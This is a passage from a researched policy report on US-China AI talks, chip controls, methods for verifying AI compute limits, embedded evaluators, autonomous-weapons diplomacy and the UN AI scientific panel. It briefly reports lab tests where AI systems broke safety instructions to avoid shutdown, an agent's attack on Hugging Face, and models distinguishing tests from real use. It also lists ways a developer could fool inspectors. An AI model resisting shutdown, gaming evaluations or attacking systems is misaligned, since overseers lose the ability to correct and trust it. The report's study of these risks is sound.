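Paul Triolo, an adviser on Chinese technology policy whom VOA interviewed, therefore thinks that both countries first need to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. The FRONTIER Act would require this in the United States. Triolo expects that an agent's unauthorised access to systems in the other country would be one trigger for a warning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, would look for serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The attack on Hugging Face would meet Triolo's threshold if the victim were in the other country,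 but it might not meet Chan's.

*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed that the two countries use the November talks to agree on risk levels and on which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information. It also called for some consequence for a government that failed to report, and for more countries to have a say. This system would be more demanding than anything the two leaders announced.

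### What the talks leave out

The published terms do not limit the size, capability or speed of development of any model, and they include no verification or penalties. VOA's experts did not expect talks on technological cooperation or comprehensive governance, and McGuire suggested that the September results might already be close to the limit of what relations between the two countries allow. Chan told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

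Chan also thinks that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to approve talks. This is in tension with the race argument, in which the lead is a reason to make no concessions. Restraint is also less risky for a country with a comfortable lead, and a leader who thought the lead was shrinking might be less willing to discuss limits a year from now.

### What each government will accept

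Trump does not oppose all regulation of AI. After Shenzhen he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they destroyed "trillions of dollars of value", as Frudd reports. At APEC he rejected "any form of globalist regulation". His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, similarly wrote in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The administration has also asked the G20, the group of major economies, not to govern AI, according to Stan. Supporters of this position can argue that national rules keep decisions with an elected government, and that a global body would be slow and might favour America's rivals. But extreme risks cross borders, so Americans could be harmed by an accident in a country whose rules their government had declined to influence.

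Beijing speaks more warmly of international rules. Its foreign ministry called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" and wants the UN to have a central role in a "fairer and more equitable" system. This is consistent with refusing to slow down, because a country that is behind has good reason to want a say in the rules and to distrust limits on the pace of development that would preserve the leader's advantage. Critics can fairly reply that China gives up little by supporting global governance while no binding global rule is close.

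The United States and China disagree most over who should make the rules. Their positions on the rules themselves are closer than they sound, since both governments say they want humans to stay in control and neither has agreed to build less capable AI.

### Chip export controls

The United States imposes one serious limit on AI development, but it applies only to other countries. Under US export controls, companies need a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. China never agreed to this limit, and American companies can still train whatever they like. The controls should slow Chinese developers, who need large numbers of chips for training.

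The H200 is the most advanced chip that Chinese companies can buy with a licence. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* describes it as a second-tier product of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was building its own chips, which he thought were "probably many years behind".

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the controls with a new interim rule. The rule restricts Chinese companies' remote access to chips in data centres abroad, where they may still rent time on chips they cannot buy. It also increases scrutiny of chip exports to several other countries. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Bessent's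 department was therefore tightening the limits on Chinese AI in the same month that it was preparing to cooperate with China on AI safety.

Those two policies can fit together. If the controls keep China well behind, the United States has time to test its models properly or even pause for a while. In the tables, this would raise the value of restraining alone above 1, because a rival short of chips gains less from continuing. If Bessent is right about Chinese chips, his case for hurrying is weaker.

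But the controls also make it harder to get China to show restraint. If Beijing sees American policy as an attempt to hold China back, it will suspect that a proposal for joint limits has the same purpose. On 1 December China's commerce ministry accused Washington of trying to suppress Chinese AI with the rules on chips and remote computing, and objected to American sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*. The controls also encourage China to make its own chips. If it succeeds, the United States will have less power to slow it down and less to offer in a bargain.

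So far the dispute has strained the talks without ending them. The leaders met in Shenzhen despite the new rule, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a friendly encounter. No public evidence links the rule to the missing November session. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. Washington could offer to relax some controls in return for limits it could verify, but Bessent said after Shenzhen that he expected no change in the policy on Nvidia's exports.

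## How compliance with a limit could be checked

The terms that Washington and Beijing published in 2026 include no verification, meaning checks by someone other than the party that made the promise. Inspectors would need to look at different things for different limits.

| Limit | What inspectors must observe | How a cheat could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | Chips, data centres and how much computing they did | Train in a hidden data centre, or disguise the training as other work |
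| Pause in training | The same, plus good evidence that no large run took place anywhere | The same |
| Capability limit | The model itself, including unreleased versions | Show the testers a weaker version |
| Duty to test before release | Company conduct, including records, staff and release decisions | Skip a test, or leave a bad result out of the records |

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, break the task into four questions:

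1. Did the developer do the computing it declared, in the way it declared?
2. Do the resulting model, data and code meet the rule?
3. Did the declared data centres do any other large-scale work?
4. Does anyone have a large data centre, or a scattered collection of chips, that they did not declare?

Anyone trying to evade a limit will exploit whichever question inspectors are worst at answering. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations on the first three questions but only 20% on the fourth, their chance of catching a deliberate violator is about 20%.

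Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. To check smaller projects, inspectors might have to intrude on small computing centres and even home computers.

### Registers of chips

A register would list the location and owner of every advanced AI chip. Manufacturers would enter new chips, owners would report each sale or move, and inspectors would pick entries at random and ask to see the chips.

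Suppose a country has a million registered chips and secretly moves 10,000 of them to a hidden site. Inspectors who check 300 registered chips at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the hidden site would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold. Checks every few months could therefore expose the site before it reached that threshold.

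That calculation doesn't cover chips that were never registered. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could trace many existing chips, but acknowledge that this would be difficult. A country that makes its own chips would also have to let inspectors into its factories.

No international register of AI chips exists yet. The closest thing is the American licensing system for chip exports. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the think tank IAPS, separates checks on where a chip is, who uses it and what they use it for. A register would help mainly with location, since a chip can stay at its registered address while a foreign customer rents it over the internet.

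A register of data centres would reveal their locations, which an enemy could use to pick targets. Baker and colleagues consider these locations less sensitive than information about models, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

### Inspections and power monitoring

Inspectors could visit data centres now if governments let them in. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that such access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could count chips, compare the building with its plans to look for hidden rooms, and install cameras that reveal tampering. The host would worry about spying, so its staff would probably escort the inspectors.

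Inspectors can't tell what a chip is computing by looking at it, but its electricity use provides some evidence. The operator would declare the jobs its chips were running, and inspectors would estimate how much power and time those jobs should take. If sensors recorded much more power than estimated, or the declared jobs seemed unexpectedly slow, the chips might also be running undeclared jobs.

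Engineers still have to develop sensors that both sides trust and better ways of estimating the expected power use. Even then, the estimates would be imprecise. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, a 5% error could hide the work of 5,000 chips. At the same speed as before, they would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about two months but would need 19 months to reach 10²⁶. Power monitoring is therefore much better suited to a high cap than a low one.

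The sensors could themselves be spying devices, so Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on a simple, open design and keep the sensors off the internet. Precise measurement would also be expensive. One sensor per chip would mean millions of devices, while one per rack of servers would require fewer but leave a larger margin of error.

None of this helps with a site that inspectors don't know about. Satellite images can reveal a suspicious building, but a government could put its chips underground or spread a training run across many small sites. It would then have to keep everyone involved quiet. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. Governments could soon use whistleblower programmes, interviews and espionage to look for secret projects, because these methods need little new technology. A small, carefully chosen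 team might still keep the secret, and developers will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering.

### Reporting built into hardware

A chip could also log its own work. Many chips already have secure boot, which is meant to ensure that they run only approved system software. That software could record which model, code and data the chip processed, then sign the log with a secret key so that inspectors would notice a forgery. Baker and colleagues describe how engineers might stop an owner from deleting logs, but such a system remains a proposal.

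Confidential computing lets one party run an agreed test on another's encrypted data and learn only the result. Companies including Nvidia and Huawei have built or announced versions of it. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic to run confidential safety tests.

If a reporting feature built into chips worked perfectly, inspectors would learn whether a developer had complied and almost nothing else. But in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module, and in 2024 alone researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in similar Intel and AMD security technologies. Owners usually cannot repair a flaw in the hardware itself. Baker and colleagues give the example of replacing four million chips at $30,000 each, which would cost $120 billion. Each government would also have to trust chips designed by its rival's companies, and inspectors would get no reports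 from chips without the feature.

Some researchers want chips that block forbidden computations. Even a hidden data centre using these chips could not be used to break the limit, but whoever controlled the permissions might be able to shut down a rival's data centres. Requiring several parties to approve each shutdown would reduce that danger.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) see more promise in separate devices that record traffic between chips than in new chip features. They think the devices might take only months of focused work, while new chip features would take years to spread. The devices would produce cryptographic commitments, short codes that do not reveal the data but let inspectors check later that nobody has changed it. A neutral data centre that both sides had built and secured together would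 then test the data without letting either side copy it. It is still unknown how costly and difficult this would be on a large scale.

### Recomputing samples of a training run

Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating some of the calculations. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original and might be inconclusive. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that two genuine runs that start from different random numbers end with different, equally valid parameters. But if the developer has saved the model's exact state and the order of its data, another computer can reproduce a few training steps almost exactly.

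The check would work like this:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's state and gives inspectors a cryptographic commitment to each saved state and to the data that came next.
2. After training, inspectors choose segments at random.
3. They rerun those segments on computers they trust and compare the results with the saved states.

Suppose a run has 1,000 segments, 10 of them are false, and inspectors recheck 100. A segment might be false because the developer secretly trained on forbidden data, for example. Assume also that a false segment always fails the check. The first false segment has a 900 in 1,000 chance of escaping the sample. If it does, the second has an 899 in 999 chance, and so on for all ten:

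(900 ÷ 1,000) × (899 ÷ 999) × … × (891 ÷ 991) ≈ 0.35

The inspectors therefore have about a 65% chance of catching at least one false segment. To reach 95%, they would have to recheck about 260 segments, or more than a quarter of the run. If only one segment were false, 100 checks would have a 10% chance of catching it.

Even a 65% chance of being caught may deter a company that expects more inspections. If it cheated in the same way on three runs, it would have about a 4% chance of passing all three checks. But these figures generously assume that false segments always fail. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so inspectors have to accept small mismatches, and a clever developer might fake results that fall within the allowed range. If a false segment failed only 80% of the time, the chance of catching the cheat in one run would fall from 65% to about 57%.

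Checking a declared run by recomputing a segment of it exposes a developer's most valuable secrets, because it requires the model's parameters, code and data. Baker and colleagues propose doing this in a "trusted cluster", where inspectors control the computers and the developer controls what information leaves the building. Recomputing cannot reveal a run that nobody declared, so inspectors would also need power monitoring or network recorders.

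### Evaluators inside companies

Inspectors can't learn from a power meter whether a company ignored a worrying test result. Embedded evaluators might find out, because they work inside the company with some of the access its employees have. The evaluation company Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders who test only the final version of a model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because it happened much earlier in development. Apollo is right about the timing, though it benefits from demand for evaluators.

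Both leading American developers now have such evaluators. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and tools similar to those of its own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its findings without prior approval, though Anthropic can remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of model design. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR can publicly object if it thinks Anthropic has removed too much.

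OpenAI's programme, announced in November with four outside organisations, is narrower. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo can examine code, training data and unfinished versions of models, but only for models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI. The company can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not simply because the information is unflattering.

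Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for this work yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

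METR's study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models better shows what insiders can discover. METR had about 11 weeks of access to internal data and concluded that Anthropic's public risk report had understated how much its development was speeding up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, which readers of the public report could not have checked.

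METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing the details could give others "a road map" for going faster. His concern is reasonable, but the public still can't fully check the assessment and has to rely on METR's judgement.

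That judgement is worth less if the evaluator depends on the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be independent and rules out those who own shares in the company. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the first evaluator it named, the consulting firm Accenture, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic also reserves the right to approve reports from evaluators new to it.

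Evaluators inside one company learn little about its competitors and nothing about a secret government laboratory. China would also have little reason to trust an American nonprofit that an American company had invited in. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues studied past arms control inspections in *Who Watches?* and recommended bilateral agreements under which governments oversee AI laboratories while states prepare a wider international institution.

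### The comparison with nuclear inspection

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Its work is a useful model because enrichment plants and AI data centres are both large, expensive and hard to hide. Baker and colleagues adapted their four questions from an IAEA framework. The agency already uses tamper-evident cameras and compares buildings with their plans. It reports violations, mainly to the UN Security Council, but does not punish them itself.

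The comparison with nuclear inspections is weaker for a trained model. Inspectors can weigh uranium and notice when some is missing. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Copying it leaves the original in place, so counting does not reveal the theft. Chip registers and power monitoring can help inspectors stop a forbidden training run, but they are almost useless for recovering a model that has already spread.

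More efficient algorithms also reduce the computing needed for a given AI ability, whereas the amount of uranium or plutonium needed for a bomb changes little. If the computing needed for a dangerous ability halved every year, inspectors who could reliably find a hidden site with 16,000 chips would have to find one with 1,000 four years later. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that verification could prevent the development of a particular ability indefinitely. Inspectors could still monitor the most advanced models, which would give people time to prepare defences before the same abilities needed far fewer chips.

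Nuclear inspection has political weaknesses too. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies instead of finding them itself. In a proposal for an AI inspectorate, Uppsala University (2026) notes that states have historically not requested special inspections when the suspected violator had a powerful ally. The proposed inspectorate would monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud services, and unusual readings would automatically trigger an inspection, so no government would have to make an accusation.

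### Whether verification is feasible soon

Harack and colleagues, who are among the optimists, conclude that states cannot yet verify rules on computing in data centres but could do so within a few years if they made a serious effort. They conclude this even after assuming that developers can train models across many small sites and that algorithms improve quickly. Baker and colleagues also found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, and Scher and Thiergart think political will could make up for much of the missing technology. But the three papers are not fully independent, because Scher and Miles Brundage, a co-author of the RAND paper, also co-wrote the Oxford report.

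The best reasons for doubt come from the same research. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until engineers have made substantial progress. Many of the devices have not been built or tested. An earlier survey, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), gives an example of how to evade each of the ten methods it covers. Governments would also have to admit inspectors to data centres that may do military work. Even the optimistic estimate counts from when governments begin a serious effort, and the US-China talks have not yet reached that point.

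A treaty in 2027 would have to rely mostly on inspections, intelligence and people inside companies. Those methods could probably expose a very large training run in a known data centre, but they would be much less reliable against a small secret one. A capability limit would be even harder to verify, because inspectors with full access to a model would still depend on tests that the model may distinguish from ordinary use.

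A limit meant to make accidents less likely can be worthwhile even if some small violations go unnoticed. But a government that fears a decisive defeat would not be satisfied with a 65% chance of detecting a violation.

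## Human control over weapons

States have spent longer trying to agree on a binding international limit for autonomous weapons than for any other use of algorithms, and they still do not have one. Unlike frontier models, most of these weapons would fall below a threshold based on training compute, because a cheap drone with a small chip can pick its own target. Diplomats have therefore tried to define what the weapon does and what a person must still decide.

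### Defining the weapon and the control

An autonomous weapon chooses its own targets, so the person who switches it on probably won't know whom or what it will hit, or when and where. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, warns of this in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

In September 2026 government experts meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states, agreed on a working definition of autonomous weapons. The June draft, quoted in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), covers weapons that can find, choose and attack a target without an operator stepping in. The experts' chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained the final wording on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. He said that a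 system's capability matters, whatever its designers intended. He also distinguished between a specific group of targets that soldiers have picked, such as a particular enemy formation, and a category of target. The definition covers a weapon that decides which objects in a category to attack.

The United States defines autonomous weapons differently. The U.S. delegation (2020) described a missile that can recognise enemy tanks. If an operator picks one tank and fires, the American military calls the missile semi-autonomous. If the operator sends the same missile to circle over an area and find a tank by itself, the military calls it autonomous. A definition based on capability would seem to cover the missile in both cases, but in den Bosch's remark about specific targets is partly compatible with the American view.

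Human control is harder to define. It can mean that a person approves every attack, watches and can stop the weapon, or just sets its limits beforehand. Turkey joined the September agreement on the understanding that it did not require constant direct control. Human Rights Watch (2026) wants an assurance that only a human can change the weapon's targets and mission, and that a person can deactivate it.

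### Three hard cases

Suppose a warship's crew switch on a missile-defence system that shoots down anything resembling an incoming missile. A missile flying at 900 km/h covers the last 10 kilometres in 40 seconds, which leaves little time to approve each shot. The system chooses targets within a category, so it is an autonomous weapon. Most proposals would ban some autonomous weapons and only regulate others, so this alone would not make it illegal. The ICRC would restrict a system like this by limiting what it may attack, where and for how long, and by requiring a way to turn it off. The crew can meet all those conditions, so they keep a reasonable degree of control without approving individual shots.

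While a drone's radio link works, an operator watches the video, picks the target and orders the strike, so the drone isn't acting autonomously. If the enemy jams the signal and the drone goes on to hit the vehicle the operator had already chosen, it resembles a semi-autonomous missile. If it instead finds and attacks a new target, it is an autonomous weapon, even if its maker intended it for remote control.

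An off switch is useless once a drone loses its communication link, because no command can reach it. Its users can keep control only through limits they set beforehand, such as a time limit, a boundary or an instruction not to attack if the link drops. Al Bayan's *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟*, an article in an Emirati newspaper, relays the ICRC's point that a soldier who throws down his weapon and surrenders becomes protected within seconds, but a disconnected drone may not recognize the gesture and nobody can tell it to stop.

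Conn et al. (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, warn that decision-support systems may fall outside the definition of autonomous weapons and still cause many more civilian deaths. Suppose a program recommends 60 targets to an officer who has 20 minutes to approve them, or 20 seconds each. He orders every strike, so no autonomous weapon is involved, but he cannot check the intelligence behind the recommendations in that time.

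This is the most worrying of the three cases because a treaty on autonomous weapons could fail to restrict it. A rule on human control would help only if it required that people have enough time and information to make a real decision. Panama complained that the September text left out practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control.

### From the Human Rights Council to Geneva

Christof Heyns, a UN expert on unlawful killings, wrote the 2013 report that led to the talks. Renata Dwan told Goldberg that Heyns had warned the Human Rights Council that autonomous weapons might target civilians automatically and so violate the laws of war. By 2019 the weapons convention's members had agreed on guiding principles, including that humans must remain responsible for the use of these weapons at all times.

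An attempt to go further at a review conference in December 2021 failed. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reports that Russia, the United States and other countries resisted, and that the American delegation said it preferred a non-binding text. Switzerland, speaking also for Germany, complained that some countries were misusing the consensus rule.

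Two years later the members gave the experts a narrower mandate, asking them to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The experts were to draft the elements of an agreement without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

The experts met for 30 days over three years and finished in September 2026. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting held the following week, records both relief and disappointment. The American delegate said that a shared description of these weapons had "long eluded us". Brazil regretted that the final text no longer called for the weapons to be reliable and predictable or for their use to be traceable. Norway regretted the absence of a requirement that a human authorise major changes to a weapon's mission or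 targets. Austria said that a few delegations had proposed some of the fundamental changes at the last minute.

By then, many states supported going further. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the experts' draft, including 66 of the convention's members, just over half. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The two counts measure different things, since a state can support negotiations in general without accepting a particular draft.

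### The mandate of November 2026

Before the review conference opened on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a protocol, an additional treaty under the convention, to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict others. Al Bayan, citing Reuters, says about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel argued that existing law was enough.

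Russia first objected to the agenda because it wanted to confine statements from the European Union and other observers to one session at the end of the week. The conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, soon suspended the opening meeting. On the last night, delegates argued over a few words and finished after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November.

Some delegations refused to have the word "negotiate" in the mandate, Thöni told reporters, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, says that countries agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028. In diplomacy, to elaborate an accord means to draw it up, though in ordinary English the word suggests more discussion. Yeni Şafak, relaying the Swiss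 broadcaster RTS, translates the agreed word as "develop".

The experts may therefore write the instrument, whereas the 2023 mandate covered only its elements. They may also recommend its legal form, such as a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Swiss foreign ministry says that states have 2027 and 2028 to finish the text and will then decide its form.

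The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to one was "still open", while Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, a legal advocacy group, called the result "pushing the can down the road for two more years". The experts have a more useful task than before, but any country that opposes a binding treaty can still refuse one in 2028.

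### How a few states block the rest

The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal even if 100 of the 128 members support it. Those 100 supporters would be 78% of the members, well above the 86 needed for a two-thirds majority. The rule also covers procedure, which is why Russia's complaint about the agenda could hold up a whole conference.

When a text requires consensus, a reluctant state can weaken it long before anyone formally blocks it by asking the others to delete a sentence. They will often agree if they prefer a weak text to none. This probably explains much of what was cut in September.

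Even so, several countries that want new rules would keep the talks where they are. South Africa supports negotiations but warned against moving them to another forum, because the convention brings together states with very different military interests. Singapore argued that a binding treaty would hardly be effective without the countries that can build and operate these weapons.

Willing states could instead write their own treaty. Stern notes that this largely worked for anti-personnel mines, because the states that agreed could put pressure on the rest. Negotiations could also start in the General Assembly, which can decide by vote. Such a treaty could set a standard and perhaps discourage sales of the weapons, but it would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined.

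### Where the main parties stand

| Party | What it wants |
|---|---|
| Russia | No new restrictions; each state chooses its own form of human control; the experts keep discussing |
| United States | More detail on how existing law applies, several more years of expert work and voluntary exchanges of information; no binding treaty |
| China | Further development of rules, under a mandate that all members accept |
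| The seven sponsors | A binding protocol that bans some autonomous weapons and restricts others |
| Switzerland | A binding instrument within the convention, possibly combined with political commitments |
| ICRC | A ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly or have unpredictable effects; limits on the rest |
| Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch | New binding rules without further delay |

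China's position is the least clear. In September, it welcomed the experts' text in a very short statement but did not say whether future rules should be binding. It has little need to do so as long as the United States and Russia are willing to block a treaty.

### The military case against a ban

The need for speed, as in the warship example, is a good reason to oppose a ban on all autonomous weapons, but not to oppose the sponsors' proposal or the ICRC's, since either could permit missile defence under certain conditions.

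Jamming is a harder problem, because a drone that must stop attacking when it loses contact will often fail if both sides in a war can cut each other's radio links. An army that obeyed such a rule would give up attacks that its enemy could still make. The ICRC's proposal would let a jammed drone strike an ammunition store within set limits, but not hunt for soldiers. Many commanders would consider the restriction on hunting soldiers a serious sacrifice, but the ICRC considers it necessary because a machine may not recognise surrender.

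Russia also claims that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm of war, but its September statement gave no evidence for this. The weapons might reduce harm if they aim better than frightened or exhausted soldiers. However, better aim doesn't establish whether the person in view is still a lawful target.

The argument that existing law is enough has a similar weakness. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, including autonomous ones. But the American delegation itself asked for years of further work on how those laws apply to autonomous weapons, which suggests the laws are not yet clear enough for soldiers or engineers to follow. Austria fears that each country will otherwise interpret them in its own way.

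A treaty limiting autonomous weapons would be very difficult to verify. The owner of a remotely controlled drone may be able to make it autonomous with a software update, and inspectors who counted drones would see no difference. This is a strong reason to doubt that a treaty would stop a determined cheat, but a weaker reason to have no treaty, because a clear rule would still guide armies that intend to obey the law and make violations easier to prosecute after a war.

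### What Trump and Xi agreed

The two leaders discussed the same subject in Shenzhen two days before the Geneva conference ended. Bessent's account to CNBC, as reported by VOA, is the main evidence for their unwritten understanding that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI.

Xi's agreement with President Biden on nuclear weapons in November 2024 was narrower, because it concerned only the decision to use them, and firmer, because both governments included it in their published accounts. Neither agreement is legally binding or provides for verification, but each government can hold the other to the wording of the written one.

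The nuclear commitment was also easier to make, because few people can order a nuclear strike and leaders don't want to give up that decision to a machine. Bessent's version covers far more decisions but requires only that humans be "involved". The officer with 20 seconds per target would meet that requirement.

After the Shenzhen understanding, the United States continued to oppose a binding treaty in Geneva. A government can, without contradiction, favour human involvement as its own policy and refuse a legal duty to maintain it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's advice. He wants governments to work out in advance concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts, widens or prolongs a war.

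## The United Nations and the countries without frontier developers

Very few countries could build a frontier model, though dozens could buy or build an autonomous weapon. Nearly all the companies that build these models are American or Chinese, but people everywhere would suffer if a model helped someone spread a disease or shut down power grids. Governments therefore disagree about whether all states should set limits on frontier models or only the few that host the developers.

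### Universal talks or a small group

The main argument for universal talks is that people should have a say in risks that others impose on them. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a report by a United Nations advisory body, adds the practical argument that national rules alone cannot cover AI, because companies build it and people use it across borders.

If only the host country decides which precautions to take, it may ignore most of the people at risk. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States. Suppose an accident with an American model would harm people in every country equally. An American government that considered only its own citizens would count one twenty-fifth of the harm, and would reject any precaution that cost more than that. The United States and China together have about a fifth of the world's people, so their two governments would still overlook most of the victims.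 This matters less for human extinction, because the host country would lose everyone too, than for harm that a rich country could survive better than a poor one, such as a wave of cyberattacks on hospitals.

Most countries in universal talks have no frontier developers to restrain. If 190 governments agreed to cap training compute and the United States and China did not, the cap would miss nearly every frontier developer. Large groups also find it harder to agree. If each state independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, there would be a 95% chance that five states all accepted it, but only a 14% chance that all 193 UN members did. In practice, governments don't always decide independently, because they often follow a regional group. The General Assembly can also decide by vote, but its resolutions on a subject like this are not binding.

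A small group could act more quickly. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters is in the United States and 15% is in China. The two countries may also agree on more than their speeches suggest. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* describes a study that found policymakers in very different political systems worry about the same four extreme risks, including cyberattacks on infrastructure and nuclear command systems.

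However, a small group of countries may write rules that suit itself. A cap on new training runs, for example, could leave American and Chinese companies with the strongest models and forbid everyone else to catch up. The two countries may also be unable to enforce limits alone. The Dutch company ASML and Taiwan's TSMC each hold at least 80% of the world market for an essential step in making advanced chips, and a developer facing limits at home could look for a data centre in a third country.

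Some forums fall between the two. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that France involved India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt in this year's G7 discussions, which covered incident sharing and AI infrastructure. But countries outside the G7 can attend only if the host invites them.

Talks among a few states can also come before talks among all of them. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted much of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Nearly every other state then joined, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. States without the weapons have complained ever since that the nuclear powers kept theirs. Countries without frontier developers could reasonably conclude that they should secure their benefits from any AI agreement early.

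### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

In September 2024 UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology that called for two new bodies on AI. The General Assembly created both by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from 37 countries, including two each from the United States and China. All members serve in a personal capacity. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who also led the *International AI Safety Report*, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The panel reviews evidence but does not recommend policies. Its mandate excludes military AI, so it did not examine autonomous weapons.

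The Global Dialogue meets once a year. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* quotes its purpose as "to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned". The Dialogue is also supposed to help close the digital divides between and within countries. Its mandate does not require governments to negotiate a text, and the main result is a summary by the two co-chairs. It would therefore be unfair to call the first meeting a failure for ending without an agreement. A critic could fairly ask, though, why governments gave their only universal forum on AI so little to decide.

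### What the panel found

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, after about six weeks of writing. It found no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous AI systems and no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions. It cited laboratory tests in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. It also warned that confidence in a model's safety depends largely on the developer's goodwill, because companies design most of the tests and choose which results to share with governments. The attack on Hugging Face, which became public 15 days later, supported both warnings with evidence from outside the laboratory.

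These findings are not fully independent of the February review by Bengio and colleagues. Bengio led both projects, and the panel repeatedly cites the earlier review, including for the evidence dilemma. The panel's members include scientists from Russia, Iran, Israel and India as well as the two leading AI powers. This broader backing makes the warnings harder to dismiss as one country's propaganda, though no member had to endorse every point. Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most disputed findings had needed the most evidence.

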